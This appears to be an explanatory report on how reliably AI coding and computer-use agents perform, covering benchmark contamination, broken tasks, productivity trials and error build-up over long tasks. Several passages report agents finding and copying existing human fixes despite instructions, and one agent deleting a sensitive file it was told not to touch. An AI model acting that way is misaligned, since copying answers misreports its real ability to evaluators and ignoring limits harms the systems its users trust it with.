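Contamination is the opposite error, and it occurs when a benchmark's problems or solutions appear in a model's training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models for memorized material. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from one fix word for word, and GPT-5.2 also reproduced a fix.

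Memory raises scores because a model that remembers a fix doesn't have to work it out, and it can also help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of Django had introduced this setting. A model that has seen the answer can therefore pass a faulty test that a model working only from the description can fail. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination adds in total, and we can't work that out from a model's ability to recall some fixes under questioning.

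Neither error explains the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments. METR compared the two on the same patches, and maintainers would probably also have approved a patch that a model had copied from memory.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July after auditing the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks were broken. The best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 percent.

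Some of the broken tasks had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, which lower scores. Others had tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes passed. The engineers who reviewed the tasks for OpenAI judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and OpenAI's partly automated review put the figure at 4.1 percent. By either count, at least 23 percent of the tasks had one of the other faults, yet the best model failed fewer than 20 percent. It must have passed some tasks that a correct solution could easily have failed, whether by luck, by memory or by finding the answer.

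An agent may pass the tests by finding an existing solution instead of writing its own. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. In METR's study of 18 tasks, the agent sometimes found the human solution on GitHub, despite instructions not to look at later code. METR excluded those attempts.

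Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, gives second-hand figures from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and a competing model. Cursor reportedly traced 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro to fixes the model had looked up. When Cursor blocked the records and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The drop is much smaller than the share of looked-up fixes, so the model could apparently have solved most of those problems itself. Some of the drop could also come from losing access to legitimate documentation.

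### Whether developers work faster

Even fair grading of patches doesn't show whether AI helps people finish their work sooner. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). According to Fortune, 16 software engineers took part, and they expected AI to make them faster. They chose real tasks from projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. On average, the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). At the time, the best models could solve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified by themselves.

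Random assignment makes this the best design discussed here for showing cause and effect. Developers could not save AI for the easy tasks, so task difficulty probably doesn't explain the difference. But the result applies to a small group of experts working on mature projects with the tools available from February to June 2025.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Using data from more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones. The intervals run from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones, so it is possible that AI had no effect on either group's speed.

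By then the design had become unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Random assignment can't correct for this, since it only applies to the tasks developers submit. Some developers also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

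METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 and that its estimates of the speedup are too low. It also calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the change. The 19 percent slowdown is therefore a sound finding about early 2025, but it doesn't describe current tools well.

Surveys avoid the problem of withheld tasks but rely on people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI. Value can differ from speed: if a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in minutes instead of days, but the chart was never worth days of work, the time saved exaggerates the benefit. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* puts the reported gains in value at 1.4 to 2 times. These estimates call for caution because developers in the first trial expected to be faster and were slower.

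### Whether companies produce more software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one software company over more than two years. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

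Not all of that increase is due to AI, because other things changed at the company during the same period. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. About 12 percent came when a developer first used the tools, and the rest built up with use. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and those with a lot to produce may have used it more. Two stricter methods that estimate a single average effect put it at about 14 and 18 percent, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

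The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the extra pull requests were not just old ones cut into pieces. After adoption, output rose by about 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 and by about 12 percent in older ones, though the latter increase was not statistically significant. This fits METR's finding that AI did not help experts on mature projects in early 2025. He and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound for the industry because conditions at the company were so favourable.

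Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests tripled, but the number of human reviewers rose by only half, so each had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. AI reviewers covered about 84 percent by the end, up from 19 percent. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to merging.

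The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that share would not reveal code that works now and will be hard to maintain. A merged patch at this company is also weaker evidence of usable code than it was two years earlier, because by April 2026 almost a third of its pull requests had no human review. METR's maintainers, by contrast, read every patch they accepted.

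Data from many more companies look less favourable. O'Reilly reports on an analysis by CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams. Overall activity rose by 59 percent, but the median team's activity on the main branch, where finished code goes, fell by 7 percent. These figures show that code is accumulating before it reaches the main branch, but they don't isolate the effect of AI.

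*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, because people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects but published only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

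Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can replace the other, at 0.25. With equal weights, which are chosen here only for illustration, the output of a stage is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

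where *X* is the code arriving from the previous stage and *H* is the human effort spent reviewing and finishing it. If both start at 1, *Y* is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by only 21 percent, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by no more than 26 percent. Output doubles only if human effort doubles too, or if AI takes over the later stages as well.

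People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool's effect look larger than it is. To limit this bias, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and, as a check, ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They cannot rule out the bias entirely without random assignment. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of output, because a release can contain one small fix or a year's work. If developers now put more into each release, 30 percent more releases could mean much more than 30 percent more software.

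Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, to see whether people used the additional software. The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of them. A growing share of new apps attracts almost no users. The data can't show whether these apps are worse or whether people haven't found them yet. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

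## Succeeding once and succeeding every time

People could check much less of an agent's work if they knew that it succeeded every time. Most benchmarks don't measure this. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) point out in *Beyond pass@1* that existing benchmarks test whether a model succeeds on a single attempt, while people who deploy agents need them to succeed consistently.

### Two ways to count repeated attempts

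Researchers use two measures when an agent attempts the same task several times. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is pass@*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is pass^*k*. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the others, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

An agent that completes a task 90 percent of the time has a 99.99 percent chance of completing it at least once in four attempts, but only a 66 percent chance of completing it all four times.

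A benchmark score averages over many tasks, so it can hide how an agent's failures are distributed. Suppose two agents both score 75 percent on single attempts. The first always completes three-quarters of the tasks and never completes the rest, so its pass@4 (at least one success in four attempts) and pass^4 (success in all four) are both 75 percent. The second has a 75 percent chance of completing any task on each attempt, so its pass@4 is 99.6 percent and its pass^4 is 32 percent. The two agents tie on a leaderboard of single attempts. If the leaderboard instead counts the best of four attempts, the second agent is well ahead, even though its user can't rely on it for any task.

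Counting the best attempt makes sense if someone can easily tell which attempt worked. A programmer with good tests can run an agent four times and keep the version that passes, but few household or office chores have such a test.

### The same Mac chores in four versions

Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) report both measures in *MacAgentBench*, a test of agents that do chores on a Mac. The tasks include setting up a weekly calendar event, finding the latest one-time code in an inbox and making subtitles for a recording. A script checks the computer's files, settings and application data to decide whether the agent succeeded. The best result came from Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a harness that gives the model a command line and "skills", ready-made instructions for common chores.

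| Model and harness | One attempt | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 73.7% | 85.2% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 60.7% | 82.8% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screenshots, mouse and keyboard only | 39.2% | 48.5% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots, mouse and keyboard only | 58.4% | 79.9% | 36.7% |

In OpenClaw, the two models score almost the same when only one of four attempts has to succeed, but Claude is 20 points ahead when all four do.

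The three figures for Claude in OpenClaw come from the same model and harness, so we can compare them with the formulas. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a 73.7 percent success rate would give a pass@4 of 99.5 percent and a pass^4 of 29.5 percent. The actual figures, 85.2 and 58.6 percent, are much closer together, so Claude's failures must be concentrated in particular tasks.

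Fu and colleagues made the benchmark's 676 tasks by writing four versions of each of 169 originals, changing the wording and details such as file names and dates. All the published percentages for four attempts match whole numbers of originals, so the "four attempts" were apparently one attempt at each version. If so, Claude completed all four versions of 99 originals, some versions of 45 and no version of 25. If the originals had all been equally difficult, it would have completed all four versions of only about 50 and failed every version of at most one. GPT-5's results on METR's two-hour tasks were split similarly.

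The 58.6 percent reflects both chance and the agent's sensitivity to changes in wording and detail, so an agent that repeats exactly the same chore every morning might be more consistent.

The skill library is probably one reason for the concentration. Claude in OpenClaw succeeded at 89.4 percent of the tasks that a skill clearly covered and 45.6 percent of those that no skill covered. With screenshots, mouse and keyboard alone, Claude succeeded at only 16.2 percent of the tasks without a skill, but five of the eight models did better on those tasks that way than in OpenClaw. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* concludes that OpenClaw lost its edge completely on tasks without a skill, which is too strong for Claude.

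Faulty scoring may account for a few of the tasks that Claude never completed. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on another computer-use model, notes that the official scoring script gave no credit for any of the benchmark's 12 clock tasks, presumably three original tasks in four versions each. But Fu and colleagues had checked the logs of Claude's run by hand and found no scoring errors. The Qwen-CUA tests also ran on physical Mac minis instead of virtual machines, so the fault could be specific to that setup.

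Concentrated failures make a trial run more informative for someone who wants to leave such an agent running unattended. If Claude completes one version of a chore, it has about an 80 percent chance of completing the other three (58.6 divided by 73.7). If all chores were equally hard, the chance would be 40 percent. One success is still not enough to rely on, because Claude would fail at least one of the other three versions for about one chore in five. It is safer to test each chore several times, with different details, and hand over only those that Claude completes every time.

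Concentrated failures also make retrying less useful. After one failure, there is a 56 percent chance that Claude will fail the other three versions too, compared with 2 percent if all tasks were equally hard. Retrying also requires somebody to notice the first failure, and Help Net Security points out that the owner of an unattended machine may learn of it only when a user complains.

A failed attempt can also leave the computer changed. Of the 140 tasks that involve several applications, Claude completed 63.6 percent but reached 75 percent of their intermediate goals, so some of its failed runs had done part of the work. One of these tasks is to create a calendar and add three events. Each attempt in the benchmark starts on a fresh virtual machine, but on a real computer, a second attempt might create a second calendar next to the half-finished one.

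### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of whether models answer very easy questions correctly every time. The test, described in the technical report *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), has 544 text and image prompts covering 20 kinds of elementary skill. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

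The models answer in a single turn without tools. Kelly and colleagues chose this format so that the results would reflect the model and not its harness. The test therefore doesn't measure agents directly. An agent could do better by zooming in on an image or writing a short program to count letters. It could also do worse, because it has to get many steps right in a row.

The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) had already used natural variations in simple problems to expose models' weaknesses, in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. The new test combines such variations with repeated attempts.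 A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single attempt and solved every family at least once, but on average they got all 16 answers right in 85.8 percent of families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 percent. Faisal reports 80.5 percent for Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6 percent for the weakest model. Claude Fable 5.2's result shows that a high rank on the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't guarantee consistency on easy questions.

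The 100 percent figure is easy to reach if one correct answer in 16 is enough, as Faisal's description implies, because a model that got half its answers wrong would still solve practically every family. Kelly and colleagues measure unreliability by the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time. When a model solves nearly every family at least once, this gap is essentially just the share of families in which it makes any mistake.

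The 92.4 percent is much harder to reach. If GPT-6.2 Astra had the same chance of success on every answer, it would need to be right 99.5 percent of the time to get all 16 answers right in 92.4 percent of families (0.995 to the power of 16 is about 0.92). Its actual accuracy on single attempts was 97.8 percent. At that rate, only 70 percent of families would have been free of mistakes if the errors had been spread evenly.

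Its errors must therefore be concentrated, as Claude's were on the Mac chores. An accuracy of 97.8 percent means an average of 0.35 wrong answers in every 16. Only 7.6 percent of families contain any wrong answers, so those families must average between four and five each. Consistently failing one of the four variants would give roughly this average, but so would other patterns.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues look for rare failures in models that score almost perfectly on ordinary benchmarks. They varied the details of school mathematics word problems and found that some problems made capable models fail systematically, not at random. Sampling more of the cases where failure was likely took up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. The models they name, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

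### Where the easy questions go wrong

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Faisal attributes 31 percent of all wrong answers to misjudging positions, directions or paths in an image, and 23 percent to miscounting objects. More reasoning time helped models far less on visual tasks than on tasks with text and symbols, probably because a model that has misread an image keeps reasoning from the wrong facts.

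Such errors matter for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In MacAgentBench, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly doubled its success rate when OpenClaw let it use the command line and skills as well as the screen. But GPT-5.4 gained only about two points from the same change, and the skills contributed to Claude's gain, so poor vision is at most part of the explanation.

DeepMind chose the questions in a way that makes models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues collected widely shared social media posts about elementary mistakes by AI models, then wrote new questions that tested similar skills. A seed question had to be simple to explain and easy to solve without expertise, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. At least one of five models from the spring of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also had to get it wrong at least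 once in four attempts.

That last requirement was less strict than it sounds, because five models with four attempts each had 20 chances to make a mistake. If each attempt had a 95 percent chance of being correct, and errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would still be 64 percent. The test can therefore include questions that most models nearly always got right.

In Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, DeepMind reports "significant progress" on the test over the previous six months but gives no figures. Some of that progress may come from how the questions were chosen. Each question was included because one of the spring models had failed it, with no such requirement for newer models. The spring models may therefore score lower than they would on other questions of the same difficulty, which would exaggerate the newer models' improvement.

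Future versions could instead understate progress. Google is inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, with $50,000 in prizes, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). If DeepMind keeps adding questions that models fail and dropping those they have mastered, scores could stay flat while models improve.

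A test with a target of 100 percent also needs an almost perfect answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that wrong labels are common in existing benchmarks and can hide models' remaining failures. On Humanity's First Exam, one wrong label could make a perfect model fail a whole family and lower its score by 0.7 points. At least three of the four people who answered each seed question got it right, which offers some protection against wrong labels.

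### When to compare models with people

When an agent takes over a chore from a person, the fair comparison is that person's error rate after any corrections they would normally make. The standard should be stricter if the agent replaces an ordinary program, because a working script that adds an event to a calendar every Monday fails far less often than one week in ten.

The reliability a system needs also depends on how many tasks it handles. Kim and colleagues note that a system with 99.9 percent accuracy fails 1,000 times in a million queries. With 99.999 percent accuracy, or "five nines", it would fail ten times. A company that answers a million queries a day may need the higher standard even if its staff were never that accurate, because nobody could check that many answers by hand.

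People also tend to make different mistakes, so a second person often catches what the first one missed. Copies of the same model are more likely to fail on the same questions, so asking the model again is a poor substitute for asking a colleague. A model's errors can therefore be harder to guard against than a person's, even when their error rates are the same.

In Humanity's First Exam, people's single attempts at the seed questions were correct 90.8 percent of the time, according to Faisal. Four people answered each question, and DeepMind kept only questions that at least three of them got right and at least one of the spring models got wrong. This means that somebody made a mistake on about 50 of the 136 seeds. The best models scored higher, at 96 to 98 percent, even though the selection favoured people, but the models' figure also covers the variants.

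On the stricter measure, these people could have averaged at most about 91 percent, because getting all 16 answers in a family right requires getting the seed right. If their errors had been spread evenly over all the prompts, they would have averaged about 21 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4 percent is slightly above the upper limit, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 fall between the two figures.

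This doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is more reliable than a careful person. Some of the human errors may have been slips by people with little reason to double-check, and the upper limit is too close to the model's score to rank them firmly. The questions are easy in the sense that most people get each one right, but one person working alone will still make mistakes. A majority vote among the four would have been right on every seed.

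## How errors build up over long tasks

An agent that almost never makes a mistake on any one step can still fail most tasks that have hundreds of steps. The arithmetic is the same as for pass^k, with the steps of one task in place of repeated attempts. Small gains in reliability per step can therefore produce steep growth in time horizons. This calculation is too simple, because agents can repair some mistakes, and a mistake can make later steps harder.

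### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose an agent completes each step with probability *p*, the steps don't affect each other, and a single failed step ruins the task. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. To find the length that the agent completes at a success rate *s*, set *pⁿ* equal to *s* and take logarithms of both sides:

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Success per step | Steps completed at 50% | Steps completed at 80% | Chance of completing 500 steps |
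|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | practically zero |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 95% |

Raising single-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one point to the score but makes the 50 percent horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, ten times longer. For small error rates, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the horizon. If developers halve the error rate every few months, the horizon grows exponentially while the single-step score rises only from 99 to 99.5 to 99.75 percent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short benchmarks can give a false impression of slowing progress for this reason.

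The table also shows why a high score on short tasks is a poor predictor of success on long ones. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right would finish a 500-step job less than 1 percent of the time.

### Ord's half-life and the 80 percent horizon

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord therefore measured length by the time a person needs, as METR does. He proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning that the risk of failing in the next minute of work is the same near the end of a task as at the beginning. The chance of success then halves with every fixed increase in length, just as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life. With a 50 percent horizon of *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

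*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Setting this to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × log₂(1.25), or about 0.32*h*, so the 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon. If horizons double every seven months, as Ord assumed, the 80 percent horizon should reach any given length about 11 months after the 50 percent horizon does. The 99 percent horizon would be 1/69 as long as the 50 percent horizon and would reach the same length more than three and a half years later.

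Ord's model fit reasonably well in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. From that, the model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's curve gave about 15. Across models, the gap was somewhat wider than Ord's model implies. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the retitled version of Kwa and colleagues' METR study, found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. The two grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days, so requiring more reliability lowered the trend line but barely changed its slope.

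Ord's formula was much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. From a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes, it predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months earlier, the 50 percent horizon had grown almost fivefold, while the 80 percent horizon, which measures more reliable performance, had less than doubled.

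Two models are too few to establish a trend, and part of the discrepancy may be measurement error. The low end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon is 109 minutes. At that value, the predicted 80 percent horizon would be 35 minutes, not far from METR's estimate of 27. METR also calculates both horizons from one fitted curve, so a few unusual results on long tasks can change the ratio between them.

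Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce the rest. Suppose Claude Opus 4.5 never fails on half the tasks of any length, and its chance of success on the other half halves with every 37 minutes of task length. It would then complete 80 percent of 27-minute tasks and 50 percent of 289-minute tasks, matching METR's estimates, even though the hazard rate is constant within every task. By 289 minutes, almost all the successes would come from the easier half. The example is invented, but GPT-5's results on METR's two-hour tasks had a similar split.

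A different mixture fits just as well, so two points on a curve aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. If 16 percent of tasks were impossible for reasons unrelated to length, such as a misleading instruction, and Ord's model held for the rest, the 80 percent horizon would again be 27 minutes.

Ord has since changed his mind. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), he now thinks that an agent's hazard rate falls as a task goes on. He drew on work by Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve,

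*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*c*)^κ)

where *c* sets the length scale and κ the shape. A κ of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a lower value means that the hazard rate falls. Hamilton found a κ of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* objects that such curves combine changes in risk during a task with differences between tasks. Demographers have long known this problem, because the frailest members of a population die first and the survivors seem to become hardier with age. Ord himself had noted in 2025 that averaging tasks with different failure rates would make the rate appear to fall. The remedy is to run agents repeatedly on the same tasks.

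The shape of the curve matters a great deal for chores that have to go right nearly every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's original model gives a 99 percent horizon of about four minutes, while extending METR's curve through the 27- and 289-minute points gives about seven seconds. Neither figure is very reliable, because Kwa and colleagues say they have too little data to measure horizons even at success rates such as 95 percent. Published time horizons therefore provide almost no information about which tasks an agent can do 99 times out of 100.

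### Recovery, memory and an agent's own mistakes

The formula *pⁿ* assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, a 1 percent error rate is no more harmful than a 0.1 percent rate without repairs, and the 50 percent horizon again grows from 69 to 693 steps. Better recovery can therefore lengthen horizons as much as better accuracy can. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 with those of a newer model and found that the newer model was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

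Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so the models only had to update a running state over many turns. The researchers then changed how many errors appeared in the record of earlier turns, while keeping its format and the turn being tested the same. The models did worse when the record contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. One plausible reason is that language models learn to continue text in the same way it began, so a record full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely.

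Larger models were no less prone to this, but reasoning before each answer reduced the effect. The leading models of late 2026 reason before they answer, so they are probably less affected than the 2025 models that answered immediately, though there is little direct evidence either way. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares nine studies of long tasks and credits only the 2025 experiment with fully testing a suspected cause by changing it.

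*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates three properties that researchers often confuse. Task length is the number of steps a task requires, context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and long-term memory is whether information from one step or session remains available later. A harness can help an agent with a short context complete a long task by summarising as it goes, though the summaries may omit something important. An agent with a very long context may still start every session with no memory of the last.

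An agent can also fail to use information it has. In one recorded failure, an agent was instructed not to modify sensitive system files but later ran a script that deleted one. The instruction was still in its context, so a larger context would not have helped.

### Experiments that make the task longer

Testing whether length itself causes failure requires lengthening a task while changing as little else as possible. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with 10,664 runs. For each of 36 combinations of model and task, it compared three ways success might fall with length, which were the geometric curve *pⁿ*, a straight line and a sudden threshold. The geometric curve fit best in 28. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length, and then their success rate collapsed.

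The simple model works fairly well when tasks differ mainly in length. This supports the idea that METR's mixture of tasks contributes to the apparent fall in the hazard rate. But the comparison did not include a curve with a falling hazard rate, so it can't rule out a real fall. The kind of task affected how quickly the success rate declined almost as much as the AI model did.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, extended tasks in four settings: websites, computer operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They either inserted extra necessary steps into a task or joined several tasks together. As the tasks grew longer, the performance of both GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined gradually and then dropped sharply, at a length that differed between settings.

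In the robot setting, GPT-5 mini's success rate fell from 93 percent on the shortest tasks to 41, 26 and 7 percent as the tasks became longer. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96 percent to 26, 11 and 4 percent. If each extension had added one more subtask as hard as the first, independent errors alone would have lowered GPT-5 mini's success rate only to 86, 79 and 74 percent. Something else must have made the longer tasks harder.

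That may have been the physical work itself. A gripper holding one cube can't pick up another, so joining two easy moves can create a new problem. The models also wrote the whole plan in advance and couldn't correct it once the arms began to move. The percentages are consistent with nine tasks attempted three times each, a small sample. In the web and operating-system settings, Wang and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5 mini had completed perfectly in a trial run. Some of those successes were probably luck, so part of the later decline would have appeared even without longer tasks.

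Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven types, with a language model doing most of the labelling. About 72.5 percent of failures arose while the agent carried out the task:

- It failed to notice or handle a change in its surroundings.
- It misread or ignored part of the instructions.
- It planned badly or chose the wrong action.
- It built on an earlier mistake.

The other 27.5 percent came from limits of the agent's design: false assumptions, information lost from its context, and instructions it ignored even though they were still in its context. One web agent had to report the total of a cancelled order. It found the figure, $365.42, but kept leaving the page to open the video games category until it reached the 60-step limit.

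These labels are a rough guide. The labelling model agreed closely with one human expert on 40 failures, but two human experts agreed less well with each other. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. But the two models they tested date from 2025, and they did not check whether newer ones fail less often or in the same proportions.

Peng and colleagues describe a cleaner test, which compares an agent's success rate on a combined task with the rate expected from its success on each part. If an agent completes each of four separate repairs 80 percent of the time, it should complete all four in 41 percent of attempts (0.8⁴). Only a lower rate, such as 10 percent, would show a special weakness on long tasks. They propose reporting the difference as a "horizon residual", the natural logarithm of the ratio of the expected rate to the observed rate,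 which is about 1.41 if the observed rate is 10 percent. Their paper sets out this method and reviews existing results but contains no new experiment.

Some of the results they review come close to such a test. ChainSWE gives coding agents 304 bugs in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when starting each one from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5 percent when building on their own earlier changes. Under the simple model, the success rate per bug would have stayed the same. Of the 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs the same systems had fixed from the correct version. Chance explains some of these, because an agent that fixes a bug once may fail the next time. But chance can't easily explain a drop of 22 percentage points.

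Another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, shows an even larger difference. Agents scored about 80 percent or more on separate stages of a software project, but at best 38 percent when they worked continuously on the same codebase. Peng and colleagues caution that ordinary accumulation of errors could account for some of this gap, which nobody has checked by multiplying the separate scores along each project's chain of dependencies.

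### Three hours at a terminal

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested agents on long command-line tasks, such as repairing a program that detects heatwaves in climate data. A grading program checks intermediate goals and combines the results into a reward between 0 and 1, and an agent passes a task if its reward is at least 0.95. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) kept the original tasks, fixed faults in them, added 31 more and doubled the time limit.

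| | First version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 46 | 77 |
| Models | 17 | 15 |
| Time limit | 90 minutes | Three hours |
| Best model | Grok 4.5, 28.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 48.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.2% | 41.6% |
| All runs | 6.4% | 16.8% |

Neither version varies the length of a task, so the low scores don't show that length caused them. The developers had also adjusted the original tasks until they were difficult but possible for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the first version, 79 percent of the failed runs that Li and colleagues classified ran out of time while the agent was still working. Those agents may have been too slow without making a fatal mistake. But most were not close to finishing, since their average reward ranged from 0.10 to 0.35 depending on the model.

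GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement shows how much the conditions matter. It passed seven of the 46 tasks in the first version and 14 of 47 in the corresponding part of version 2.0. The repairs to the tasks, or different model settings, are more likely to be the main reason than the extra time. After an hour, its average reward on these tasks was already 0.53, higher than any model had reached in 90 minutes in the first version.

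GPT-6 Astra did best on the 30 new tasks that involve reproducing a scientific or engineering program's behaviour from examples, passing 24. On the other 47, which include the original tasks, it passed 13, one fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model with much lower scores elsewhere.

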